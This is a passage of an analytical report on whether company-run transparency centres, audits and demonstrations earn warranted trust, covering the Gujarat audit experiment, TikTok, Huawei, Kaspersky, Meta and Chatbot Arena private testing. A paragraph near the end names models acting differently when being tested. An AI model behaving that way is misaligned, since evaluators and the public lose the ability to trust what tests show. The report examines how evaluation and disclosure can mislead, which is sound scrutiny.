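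Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same idea on software. They asked 30 people to use a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten saw fuller ones that mentioned calories and nutritional values and gave the system's degree of certainty.

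| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Agreed that the app and its algorithm were trustworthy | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Chose the recommended salad for lunch | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Chance alone would rarely produce a gap as large as two against nine, but it would produce a split of four against none about 9 per cent of the time, so the salad result is weaker evidence. The experiment also does not establish that empty explanations work as well as full ones. Six people in the full-explanation group strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared with three in the empty-explanation group, and groups of ten are too small to show whether that difference is real. All the participants had a background in information technology, and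 the stakes were low, since the worst outcome was a disappointing lunch.

Eiband and colleagues' app was a mock-up with simulated recommendations, so even the "real" explanations described calculations that no program had carried out. Under the causal test of Jacovi and colleagues, none of the extra trust in either group was warranted.

*Explaining the Unexplainable (2024)* tested 162 people online with a system that made unreliable predictions on a task they could hardly judge for themselves. Those who also saw potentially misleading explanations rated their trust significantly higher than those who saw only the predictions. But in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with an AI's answers to help them. People shown plausible but unfaithful explanations of those answers were less likely to follow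 the AI than people shown no explanation. Participants tended to go with their own intuition.

The difference between the two tasks may explain the results. Most people have an opinion about a pop song and can compare a doubtful explanation with it, but few visitors to an AI company have an opinion about whether its test for biological weapons knowledge is sound. Most visitors are probably more like the 162 people who had the unfamiliar task.

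Eiband and colleagues recommend that future studies compare real explanations with both empty explanations and no explanation. Researchers could test a company briefing this way by giving half the guests a talk of the same length and polish that contained no facts about safety. If both groups left equally confident, the facts in the real briefing would have added nothing to their confidence.

### When more information lowers trust

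Disclosure can upset people instead of reassuring them, which gives companies a reason to hold back. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) describes a class in which this happened. Students found that some teaching assistants had marked more harshly than others. They calmed down when the instructor promised a statistical adjustment, but were upset again when he showed them the original and adjusted marks.

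Kizilcec reproduced these stages in an online course where students marked one another's essays and a program adjusted the marks to correct for harsh or careless markers. His analysis covered 103 students, randomly assigned to three levels of transparency. At the low level, students saw their final mark and read that it came from their peers. At the medium level, they also read that a statistical procedure had adjusted the mark for the markers' bias and accuracy. At the high level, they also saw each marker's original mark and how the program had adjusted it. All the students then answered four questions, and Kizilcec combined their answers into a trust score from 0 to 6.

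| Level of transparency | Trust among students marked clearly lower than they had marked themselves | Trust among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Medium | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| High | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Transparency had no significant effect on trust across the whole group. Among the disappointed students, however, trust was higher with the explanation of the procedure and lower again with the figures. The study is small, with an average of about 17 students for each of the six scores in the table. Kizilcec also couldn't assign disappointment at random, so the disappointed students may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as overconfidence.

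The medium explanation mentioned "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades". Few students can have understood this well enough to judge whether it was fair, and it may have been comforting in much the same way as the nutrition app's empty reasons. The figures given at the high level lowered trust, but a student would need them to start checking the program's work. A company that designed its exhibit to raise visitors' trust scores would keep the explanation of the procedure and drop the figures.

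Governments have tried transparency on a much larger scale, often hoping to win citizens' trust. Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues (2013), in *A Cross-National Comparative Experiment on the Effect of Transparency on Trust*, ran three similar experiments in the Netherlands and three in South Korea. They gave groups of people different degrees and kinds of information about how a government body had reached a decision, what its policy was or what the policy had achieved, and measured trust with a questionnaire. The information could differ in completeness, ease of use and "color", meaning how favourably it presented the facts. In both countries transparency had a subdued and sometimes negative effect on trust, and the negative effect was much stronger in South Korea.

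Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues attribute the difference to national culture, including how people regard inequalities of power. That explanation is hard to test with only two countries, which differ in many other respects. The experiments also measured short-term reactions, so they can't show the effects of years of openness. They do suggest that an exhibit that increases trust among visitors in San Francisco may not have the same effect in Seoul.

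In an earlier experiment, *Transparency of public decision-making* (2010), Grimmelikhuijsen compared people who saw no minutes of a local council's meetings with people who saw restricted or full minutes. Those who saw more were significantly more negative about the council. Perhaps people dislike seeing ordinary politics up close, or perhaps this council deserved a lower opinion. The lower trust would be warranted only in the second case, and a trust score doesn't distinguish the two cases.

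Knowing that they can request information doesn't seem to reassure people much either. In *Latent transparency and trust in government*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin ran two survey experiments on people's awareness of their rights under American freedom-of-information law. Contrary to their expectations, awareness was unrelated or slightly negatively related to trust in government agencies. A right to probe an AI company might therefore do little to increase trust in it. The right could still make the company behave better, or expose it if it didn't, but a survey question about trust would not measure either effect.

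### The Gujarat audit experiment

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed who chose and paid the inspectors and measured whether the inspectors told the truth, whereas the experiments described above varied what people saw and measured how they felt about it.

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and water, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, audit teams needed technical qualifications and recertification every two years, could take on no more than 15 factories a year, and lost their certification if caught filing false reports. An audit firm could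 not audit the same factory more than three years in a row.

Nobody involved believed the reports. Factories told the researchers that they paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000. Some reports sold for as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. At these prices, many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements they reported.

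Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
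- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these back-checks would happen but not where.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made back-checks at factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

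Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories met the limit for suspended particles, a harmful air pollutant. Back-checks found that 59 per cent of the factories exceeded it. The auditors' readings were also oddly concentrated just below the limit, where a reading shows compliance without attracting attention. The range from three-quarters of the limit to the limit itself contained 73 per cent of the auditors' readings but only 19 per cent of the back-check readings.

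The results for all pollutants together were as follows:

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Factory chose and paid the auditor | Auditor assigned and paid from the fund |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | about 85 per cent | about 67 per cent |
| According to the back-checks | about 56 per cent | about 62 per cent |
| Difference | about 29 points | about 5 points |

The new system thus cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent but didn't end them. For suspended particles, 39 per cent of the auditors' readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the back-checks.

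The figures also give a rough likelihood ratio for a reading that shows compliance, if we assume that auditors always passed a factory that was within the limit. Under the old system they also passed about 65 per cent of the readings that were really over it, so the ratio was only about 1.5. Under the new system they passed about 14 per cent of those readings, so the ratio was about 7. A regulator who initially gave a factory a 50 per cent chance of being within the limit should move to 61 per cent after a pass under the old system and to 88 per cent after one under the new, even though the report would look the same.

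In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. A comparison within firms over the two years showed that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at a factory it was assigned to than at one that had hired it, so the improvement did not come from using more honest people. This matters for AI because developers often point to the competence and reputation of the evaluators they bring in, and the Gujarat firms reported differently under the two systems even though their staff and qualifications were the same.

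The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, a survey of both groups found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic pollution in water, that change would be about 43 milligrams per litre at factories whose waste water got no further treatment, compared with a legal limit of 30. Most of the fall came from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant.

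The share of readings within the limit rose by only about 2.7 percentage points, which was also not statistically significant. The dirtiest factories made almost all the reductions, probably because they had the most to fear from the regulator. It threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70 per cent of cases where it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where a factory was less than 50 per cent over. Accurate reports changed behaviour where somebody was likely to act on them. An AI evaluator's honest report might similarly change little if no regulator or customer would penalise the developer over its findings.

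Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package and can't say how much each one contributed. They have some evidence that performance pay mattered, because the pollution levels auditors reported under the new system had been falling and jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began, but the researchers didn't assign the bonus at random. They expect that higher pay without checks would have done little, since auditors could have pocketed the money. Back-checks alone would also have been weak, because a factory could still have hired an auditor known for leniency. Two years may have been too short for the factories or auditors to corrupt the people doing the back-checks.

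AI developers mostly choose their own outside evaluators, and Anthropic pays Accenture, whose staff are to evaluate it from the inside. The Gujarat experiment is a reason to worry about such arrangements, though it can't show that any particular evaluator slants its findings. Evaluators with many other clients may have more to lose from a scandal than a small audit firm in Surat. Duflo and colleagues found some signs that a reputation for accuracy mattered even in Gujarat, but it plainly hadn't been enough to keep auditors honest under the old system.

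Back-checks would be harder to arrange for AI. A second team can return to the same chimney with the same instruments, and the Gujarat colleges that did the back-checks never competed to audit those factories. To repeat an AI evaluation, a second team would need the same version of the model, the same tools and comparable access, and would have to be independent of both the developer and the original evaluator. This looks feasible for a fixed set of test questions. It would be much harder for a judgement such as whether managers take safety staff seriously, which a second team could not re-measure with an instrument.

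### Who turns up, and what surveys measure

About three in ten Gujarat factories filed no audit report in a given year, although the law required one. When Duflo and colleagues looked only at factories that had filed, the fall in pollution was smaller and no longer statistically significant. They think that under the old system, especially dirty factories tended not to file. Anyone who studied only the filed reports would have missed many of the worst polluters and much of the reform's effect.

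Visitor surveys have the same weakness, since people decide whether to come. Suppose a nuclear power station opens an information centre in a district of 1,000 adults, 300 of whom trust the operator. If 40 per cent of those 300 visit and 5 per cent of the other 700 do, the centre receives 120 people who trust the operator and 35 who don't. Even if the visit changed nobody's mind, 77 per cent of visitors in an exit survey would trust the operator, compared with 30 per cent of the district.

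Surveying visitors both before and after their visit removes this error. But the 35 wary people who came are probably more open to persuasion than the 665 who stayed at home, so a change in their views may not predict how the centre would affect the rest.

A better method is to invite people at random. The operator could offer free transport to 500 of 1,000 adults, chosen by lottery, and later survey all 1,000, including those who turned down the offer. Suppose 30 per cent of the invited group visit only because of the offer, and average trust is three points higher in the invited group than in the other. If the offer affected only those who came because of it, the visit raised their trust by about ten points on average. This estimate would apply only to people whom free transport can persuade to visit, who may not include committed opponents.

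An AI company decides whom to invite to its showroom and the guests decide whether to accept, so visitors are selected twice. What guests already know may also affect how much their trust changes. *Transparency and Trust in Government*, an online experiment with 570 people, started from the prediction that transparency has less effect on people with prior knowledge of a subject, because they weigh new information against what they already know. If this holds for AI, a showroom that teaches beginners to use a chatbot will change trust more than a technical briefing for specialists, though the specialists' smaller changes might be better founded.

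A poll of a random sample of the public avoids most of these problems. But as O'Neill argued about polls on doctors and journalists, it records people's attitudes and can't show whether those attitudes are right. If 60 per cent of people trust one AI developer and 40 per cent trust another, the public may have noticed a real difference in conduct, or may have seen more of the first developer's advertising. A rise in trust over several years is just as ambiguous.

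Polls can better measure whether trust is warranted by asking about matters with a known answer. A pollster could list ten safety commitments, some that the developer had kept and some that it had broken, and ask people how likely it was that the developer had kept each one. People whose trust was warranted would give higher probabilities for the kept commitments than for the broken ones, while people who simply liked the company would give high probabilities for all ten.

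Survey questions about who should test AI have a related problem. Someone who answers that independent experts should do it has a sensible preference, but hasn't specified who should choose the experts, pay them or check their work. Both groups of Gujarat auditors were officially certified outside experts, and they differed in honesty because of arrangements that a short survey question would leave out.

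### The missing comparison

Most experiments on disclosure hold trustworthiness fixed. Buell and Norton's websites gave identical results, and Kizilcec's students all had their marks from the same program. This isolates the effect of a display well, but any rise in trust would have occurred whether or not the thing on display had become more trustworthy. By contrast, the Gujarat experiment measured the accuracy of reports very carefully but did not test whether regulators came to rely more on the better ones.

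To find out whether an exhibit produces warranted trust, researchers need to vary the exhibit and the trustworthiness of the company together. They would then compare two changes:

extra warranted trust = (rise in trust caused by the exhibit at a careful company) − (rise in trust caused by the same kind of exhibit at a careless company)

If an exhibit raises trust in the careful company from 50 to 70 and trust in the careless one from 50 to 68, average trust rises by 19 points, but people distinguish between the companies by only two points.

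Jin and colleagues' game comes fairly close to this, because the experimenters knew what the silent senders were hiding and could measure how far receivers misjudged it. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), study how the accuracy of an AI system's output and its explanations affect trust, which are the right two variables. But the system they study helps people make decisions, and its users may find out within minutes that it was wrong, while people who rely on a company's promise about its next model may wait years to find out whether it was kept.

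Researchers could make the comparison with invented developers, such as the careful one and the one that sometimes ignored alerts, whose safety records the legislator's aide sampled. Each participant would read about one developer. Half would see 20 records picked by the company, and half would see 20 drawn at random. All would know how their records were chosen and that the two kinds of company were equally common.

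Bayes' rule gives a standard for judging the participants' answers. Like the aide, participants should stay at 50 per cent confidence after seeing hand-picked records and rise to about 74 per cent after seeing 20 random records with no ignored alerts. Most random samples from the careless company would include an ignored alert, which should cut confidence to zero, so average confidence in that company among participants shown random samples should be about 26 per cent. If confidence also rose to 74 per cent among those shown hand-picked records, for both companies, the experiment would have measured how far a staged exhibit reassures people who know that it is staged.

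Such an experiment needs many more people than most of those described here. If individual trust scores have a standard deviation of 20 points on a scale of 100, an experiment with about 125 people has an 80 per cent chance of detecting that an exhibit raises trust by ten points. It needs about 500 people to have the same chance of detecting that the exhibit raises trust by ten points more for a careful company than for a careless one.

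## Case reports of company-run transparency centres and research partnerships

No one has run that experiment on a real company. The nearest evidence comes from technology firms that have opened transparency centres or admitted researchers: TikTok, the telecoms manufacturer Huawei, the antivirus company Kaspersky, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. These cases can show how an exhibit might inform or mislead people, but not how often exhibits do either.

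Published cases are an unrepresentative sample. Suppose 100 companies ran such centres and 10 of the centres misled visitors. If journalists wrote about all 10 and about 10 of the 90 honest ones, half the published cases would involve misleading centres, though only a tenth of all centres misled visitors. If a centre deceived everyone permanently, no one would report the deception. Still, one documented case is enough to show that something can happen, including that a company-owned centre can produce findings that badly damage the company.

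### TikTok's Transparency and Accountability Center

TikTok announced transparency centres in Los Angeles, Washington and Singapore in 2020. American officials feared that its Chinese parent, ByteDance, was abusing users' data and could spread propaganda for the Chinese government. According to the Anchorage Daily News' *TikTok launches charm offensive amid calls to ban the app*, TikTok acknowledged that the centres were meant to counter these concerns. The pandemic kept them closed, and the company first took journalists round the Los Angeles centre on 31 January 2023. By then more than two dozen states had banned the app from government devices.

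TikTok decided what visitors saw and, because visits were by appointment only, who came. Giant screens played popular videos. In one room, visitors had a short training session and then role-played as moderators, deciding which videos broke the rules. In another, computers ran what the company called "code simulators". Alex Heath of The Verge, quoted in Pixel Envy's *TikTok Opens Transparency Centre Stunt*, said these gave a basic explanation of the recommendation algorithm, apparently pitched at a typical member of Congress. *TikTok officials go on a public charm offensive amid a stalemate* (Allyn, 2023) also describes screens showing individual lines of source code, "which did not prove illuminating".

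The complete source code was in a server room behind a neon sign. To read it, visitors had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, walk through a metal detector and lock away their phones. No journalists went in. The Anchorage Daily News reported that none of them signed the agreement, while Allyn wrote that they had no opportunity to enter. They saw a game and a tutorial instead, which they were free to write about. Visitors who read the code had the best chance of finding a fault, but they had to accept limits on what they could say about it.

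TikTok's press office also forbade close-up photographs of the screens and made everyone agree not to quote the employees who led the tour. Casey Newton, who wrote Platformer's *A visit to TikTok's transparency center*, could not quote anything from the briefing on Project Texas, the company's $1.5 billion plan for protecting American users' data. He referred readers to an article by two writers who seemed to have attended a similar briefing, so the rule can't have been meant to keep the plan secret. But it left him without an official's exact words to cite if TikTok later departed from the plan.

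Under Project Texas, the American software company Oracle would store American users' data, inspect TikTok's source code and compile the finished app. A new subsidiary with about 2,500 vetted staff and a board approved by the US government would control access to the data. Vanessa Pappas, TikTok's chief operating officer, told the journalists that the amount the company had invested showed its commitment. But TikTok was probably worth tens of billions of dollars and was fighting a ban, so it had reason to spend $1.5 billion whether or not it meant to keep ByteDance's staff away from the data. Oracle's inspections would be better evidence than the sum spent, although Oracle also stood to lose TikTok's business.

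Allyn compared the centre to "an interactive public relations museum". Newton thought it fairly clear that TikTok had a credible moderation team, but he doubted that anything on the tour had addressed his main question, which was whether any design could insulate a Chinese-owned app from the demands of China's government. He also admitted that judging Project Texas was "above my pay grade". Specialists disagreed about the plan. Jim Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Allyn that it would work. Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute objected that a few new lines of code can introduce a critical vulnerability, and that reviewers would depend on TikTok to tell them about every change.

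A month before the tour, in December 2022, TikTok had admitted that two former employees in China had improperly looked at American journalists' user data while investigating a suspected leak. The company had strongly denied that this would ever happen. The centre was still closed and played no part in the discovery. Opening it earlier would probably not have helped, because source code might show that such access was possible, but only access logs would show that someone had used it. An official told journalists that employees in China would never have this kind of access under Project Texas, but nothing in the exhibit allowed them to check this.

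### Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain

Kitchen accused TikTok of posing as transparent and leaving outsiders to find the threats, a "catch me if you can" strategy copied from Huawei's approach in Britain. That is rather unfair to the British arrangement, which caught many problems.

Huawei makes equipment for telephone and broadband networks, and British operators had installed a lot of it. The British government worried that faults or hidden access in the equipment would let someone spy on the networks or shut them down. Under an agreement with the government, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned the centre and paid its staff, who numbered 38 by the end of 2018. In that respect it resembled the old system in Gujarat, where factories paid their own auditors.

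The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* sets out the rules that limited Huawei's influence over the centre. Staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and three recruits who failed to get it in 2017 had to leave. The network operators, the centre and the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) planned the work together, and an NCSC technical director signed off the programme. The centre sent its results straight to the operators. The oversight board, which began work in 2014, was chaired by the head of the NCSC, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair, and reported every year to the National Security Adviser. The accountants Ernst & Young checked each year that the centre was operating independently of Huawei's headquarters.

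The centre evaluated 27 products in 2017 and 39 in 2018, partly by reading their source code, the instructions programmers write. Network equipment runs a binary, the machine-readable version that software builds from the source code. Reading the source code therefore shows what a network is running only if the binary was built from exactly that code. AI evaluators similarly need to know that the model they test is the one customers use.

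Huawei's headquarters had been sending the centre only a subset of the source code. It redelivered all the packages by the end of 2017, three months ahead of the deadline, and the centre's staff found that every new package contained more code than the one it replaced. Worse, Huawei's developers could not reliably produce the same binary twice from the same code, so the centre could not build the product itself to confirm that the code matched the binary. Huawei and the centre tried to fix this for four products. By July 2018 they had succeeded with one, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on other software their networks lacked.

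The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* describes why the other builds failed. Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of its tools were so old that their makers no longer supported them. More than eight years after the centre opened, the board concluded that until Huawei fixed its build process, nobody could be confident that the code the centre examined was the code running in British networks. The causes look like carelessness rather than concealment, but deliberate concealment would have left the same gap in the evidence.

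The HCSEC Oversight Board's assurances weakened as it learned more. Its *2016 Annual Report* advised that any risks to national security from Huawei's equipment had been "sufficiently mitigated". The board offered "only limited assurance" in 2018 and again in 2019, when it also published the NCSC's finding of "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security. During 2018 the centre had reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators, including default passwords and other basic mistakes, and some faults from earlier versions remained. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its engineering, which the board described as a proposed budget for "as yet unspecified activities".

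It seems more likely that the centre got better at finding old problems after 2016 than that Huawei's engineering got worse, because the British side had been pressing Huawei since 2010 about how it kept track of its code. If so, the favourable 2016 verdict was weaker evidence than it looked, even though competent people reached it under a strict procedure.

Unlike TikTok's centre, Huawei's centre revealed its owner's faults, and the NCSC called the discoveries a sign of "the model working properly". Huawei's seat on the board did not keep the findings out of the two reports, which the members agreed unanimously. A factory in Gujarat could drop an auditor who gave it a failing result, but Huawei could not easily replace an evaluation team whose clearances and work programme depended on the government, or stop the board from reporting.

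The company could still decide how to present the findings. Huawei (2019) responded that the 2019 report confirmed its technology had no "backdoors", or deliberate hidden ways in. In fact, the NCSC had written that it did not believe the defects resulted from Chinese state interference. That judgement was about the defects the centre had found, so it couldn't rule out a backdoor the centre had missed, particularly when the centre could not be sure it was reading the right code.

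The board's 2020 report again gave limited assurance. IT World Canada noted that the board also did not address whether China's government could put pressure on Huawei. In July 2020 the British government decided to stop operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) reported progress during 2020 on matching code to binaries, but no overall improvement towards the quality the NCSC expected.

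### Kaspersky and the question a code review can't answer

The concern about Kaspersky, whose antivirus software comes largely from Russia, was that a foreign government could pressure it. The United States banned the software from federal civilian and military networks starting in 2017. Through its Global Transparency Initiative, the company gives third parties access to its source code and lets "stakeholders and trusted partners" check its software updates and threat detection rules. In June 2024 the US Commerce Department nevertheless prohibited Kaspersky from supplying antivirus and cybersecurity software to anyone in the country.

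The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) sets out the department's reasoning. Russian law requires companies under its jurisdiction to help the security services, and Kaspersky did not dispute that this applied to it. Antivirus software has access to everything on a computer and receives constant updates, so the Russian government could use Kaspersky to steal data or install malicious code. Kaspersky replied that its staff in Russia could see only anonymous or aggregated data, but the department pointed out that the company's leaders could change its internal policies at will. The department also said that the risk did not depend on how well the products detected viruses.

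A review of today's code, however thorough and honest the reviewer, is poor evidence about whether the Russian government will ever make a demand. The reviewer is about as likely to find nothing wrong if the government is going to make a demand next year as if it never will, so the likelihood ratio of a clean review is close to 1. The same review could be excellent evidence that the programmers are competent.

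Kaspersky's *A shield of trust* describes a stronger proposal. An independent organisation, reporting directly to a local regulator, would review updates as Kaspersky produced them and could block any update before it reached customers. The reviewers would also have a copy of the build environment, so they could compile the code themselves and compare the result with the shipped product. This would have gone well beyond what Huawei's evaluators managed in Britain. Because it would cover future updates, my objection about next year's demands does not apply in the same way.

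The department also feared that Kaspersky might withhold updates that protect American users, which a reviewer with the power to block harmful updates could not prevent. Better Regulation's *BIS Issues First ICTS Ban Prohibiting Sales and Updates to Kaspersky Products* adds that safeguards against malicious code did not satisfy the department, because Kaspersky could still give attackers what it knew about customers' devices.

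Kaspersky complained that the department "simply ignored" its proposal. The department said that it had considered the company's proposals and answered them in an appendix, which is confidential because it contains business information, so outsiders can't judge the answer. The department's public argument concerns what Russia could make Kaspersky do, and Kaspersky (2024) called such concerns theoretical. A security regulator can reasonably act on a possibility, but the ban is not evidence of wrongdoing. Neither the code reviews nor the ban revealed any misconduct.

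### Meta's research on the 2020 election

Academics who work with a company for years should learn more than visitors do in a day. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes such partnerships as rare but the source of some of the largest social media experiments so far, and gives Meta's as the most notable example. Meta let academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected people's political attitudes during the 2020 US presidential election.

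The founders of Social Science One, an organisation that builds partnerships between companies and academics, recommended two professors, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, to Meta. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*, the two then approached fellow members of Social Science One, nearly all of whom agreed to join the research team. Meta did not choose the team, but it knew the group its members came from.

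Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, explained in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics took no pay from Meta, both sides registered their plans and hypotheses in advance, and the company had no authority to restrict the findings. The academics also had the final say over the papers' conclusions. These terms were much better than those TikTok gave its visitors.

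Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was the official observer of Meta's 2020 US election research partnership. He followed the project for three years, sat through more than 500 hours of meetings and conducted 41 interviews. Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, interviewed him about his subsequent article in *Science*. Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but did not think the project should be a model for others, because the researchers had "independence by permission from Meta".

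Meta paid for the research and kept the raw data on individual users. The academics could check code and watch Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen, but could not analyse the data themselves. Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds. It also ruled out experiments with new features, so the academics could test what happened when people left Facebook or saw posts in chronological order, but not whether a better design would reduce polarisation.

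Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. One team asked for data on who followed whom and understood that it could not have them. After *Science* accepted the paper, one of the academics expressed regret about this, and a Meta researcher replied that they could have used network data of a kind another team was using. Wagner couldn't tell whether the cause was reticence or a misunderstanding. Either way, the academics' freedom to ask questions was less useful because they didn't know what data were available.

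Meta also influenced which results came out first. Its researchers told Wagner that they expected the experiments on the platforms to show the smallest effects, and recommended finishing those papers first. The academics agreed, and the order had an innocent reason, since experiments were the quickest to analyse. But the first four of a planned 16 or 17 papers produced headlines suggesting that Facebook might not have ruined politics after all. Clegg said they added to evidence that the platforms' key features alone do not cause harmful polarisation. *Science* objected to this interpretation. Wagner agreed with the journal and added that no serious scholar had blamed social media alone. Meta could not control the papers' wording, but it was free to present them as an exhibit.

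### The algorithm that changed during the study

One of the four papers compared Facebook's usual algorithmic feed with a chronological one. Thorp and Vinson (2024) report in *Context matters in social media* that people with the chronological feed spent less time on the site but did not substantially change their political attitudes. The algorithmic feed also seemed to protect people from bad information, since its share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower.

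The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the algorithm during that time to limit false claims about voter fraud. These changes altered the usual feed, which the experiment used as its comparison. Using other data from Meta, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent from 3 November, and that the fall lasted until March 2021.

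The emergency changes affected 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If they caused the whole fall, then without them the algorithmic feed would have contained about 32 per cent less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, instead of 41 per cent less. This estimate is rough, because the two teams measured untrustworthy content differently and a surge of election rumours may have hidden part of the changes' effect.

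The original researchers replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time, and that their conclusions stood. Their paper had warned that a different ranking system might give different results. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objects that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. Both statements can be true, but a general warning helps readers much less than being told that the algorithm had changed halfway through the study.

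Meta said that it had been open about the measures. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that Wagner told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced them publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely. So the information was available, but neither the partnership nor its official observer drew readers' attention to it, and people outside the project did so four years later.

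Registering the plans in advance committed the researchers to them, but Meta could still alter its product without recording the change. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this by improving its algorithm while it knows that researchers are watching. They don't show that Meta did so, and the election gave Meta an obvious reason to make its changes when it did.

### The dataset with half the users missing

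Bagchi and colleagues relied on a dataset of links shared on Facebook, which the company had supplied to academics through Social Science One and had told them covered all users. In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the American data left out everyone without a detectable political leaning, or about half of its US users. By then researchers had used the data for around two years. ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (2021) credits Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher in Italy, with spotting the flaw, and Engadget reports that a transparency report Facebook had released that August led to the discovery. Having two disclosures about the same platform let outsiders notice that one of them was wrong.

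It would be natural to suspect that Facebook had left out whatever made it look bad. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022), in an *Addendum* to their earlier paper, found the opposite when they repeated their analysis on the corrected data:

| Source of the estimate, December 2018 | Share of clicks that went to fake news |
|---|---|
| Facebook's original dataset | 10 per cent |
| Facebook's corrected dataset | 7 per cent |
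| A representative sample of users | 2.5 per cent |

The missing users clicked on fake news less than the rest, so the error had made Facebook look worse. An outsider who assumed that every omission favoured the company would have been wrong about this one.

Most of the remaining gap, between 7 and 2.5 per cent, arises because the dataset included only links that people had shared publicly at least 100 times, and fake news is more likely than other material to be shared publicly. This distorted the estimate more than the missing users did. But Facebook had told researchers about the 100-share rule, so Allen and colleagues could measure its effect by applying it to a representative sample. They could not have measured the effect of the missing users until somebody discovered the omission.

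## Demonstrations and test results chosen by AI developers

Unlike the academics who knew about Facebook's 100-share rule, people who watch an AI demonstration or read a table of test scores seldom know what rule produced it. What they see can differ from what customers later use because the developer shows the best of many attempts or versions (selection) or shows another model or other settings (substitution). It can also differ because a model acts differently when someone is testing it (changed behaviour). Unlike selection and substitution, changed behaviour doesn't require a decision by anyone at the company, so it can spoil a demonstration by people who are trying to be honest.

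### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that the organisation LMArena operates. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for rating players who have not all met one another:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

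A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of votes, and a lead of 11 points just under 52 per cent.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They also used contests they collected between January and March 2025 to work out which companies were testing unreleased models under false names. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting the separate vision leaderboard. Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none. LMArena published a score only for the version a company released, so the public never saw how the others had done.

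Singh and colleagues simulated how much a company gains by entering many versions of a model and keeping the best. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. They also tried this on the real leaderboard, where two identical copies of a small model scored 1052 and 1069, with four models from other companies between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

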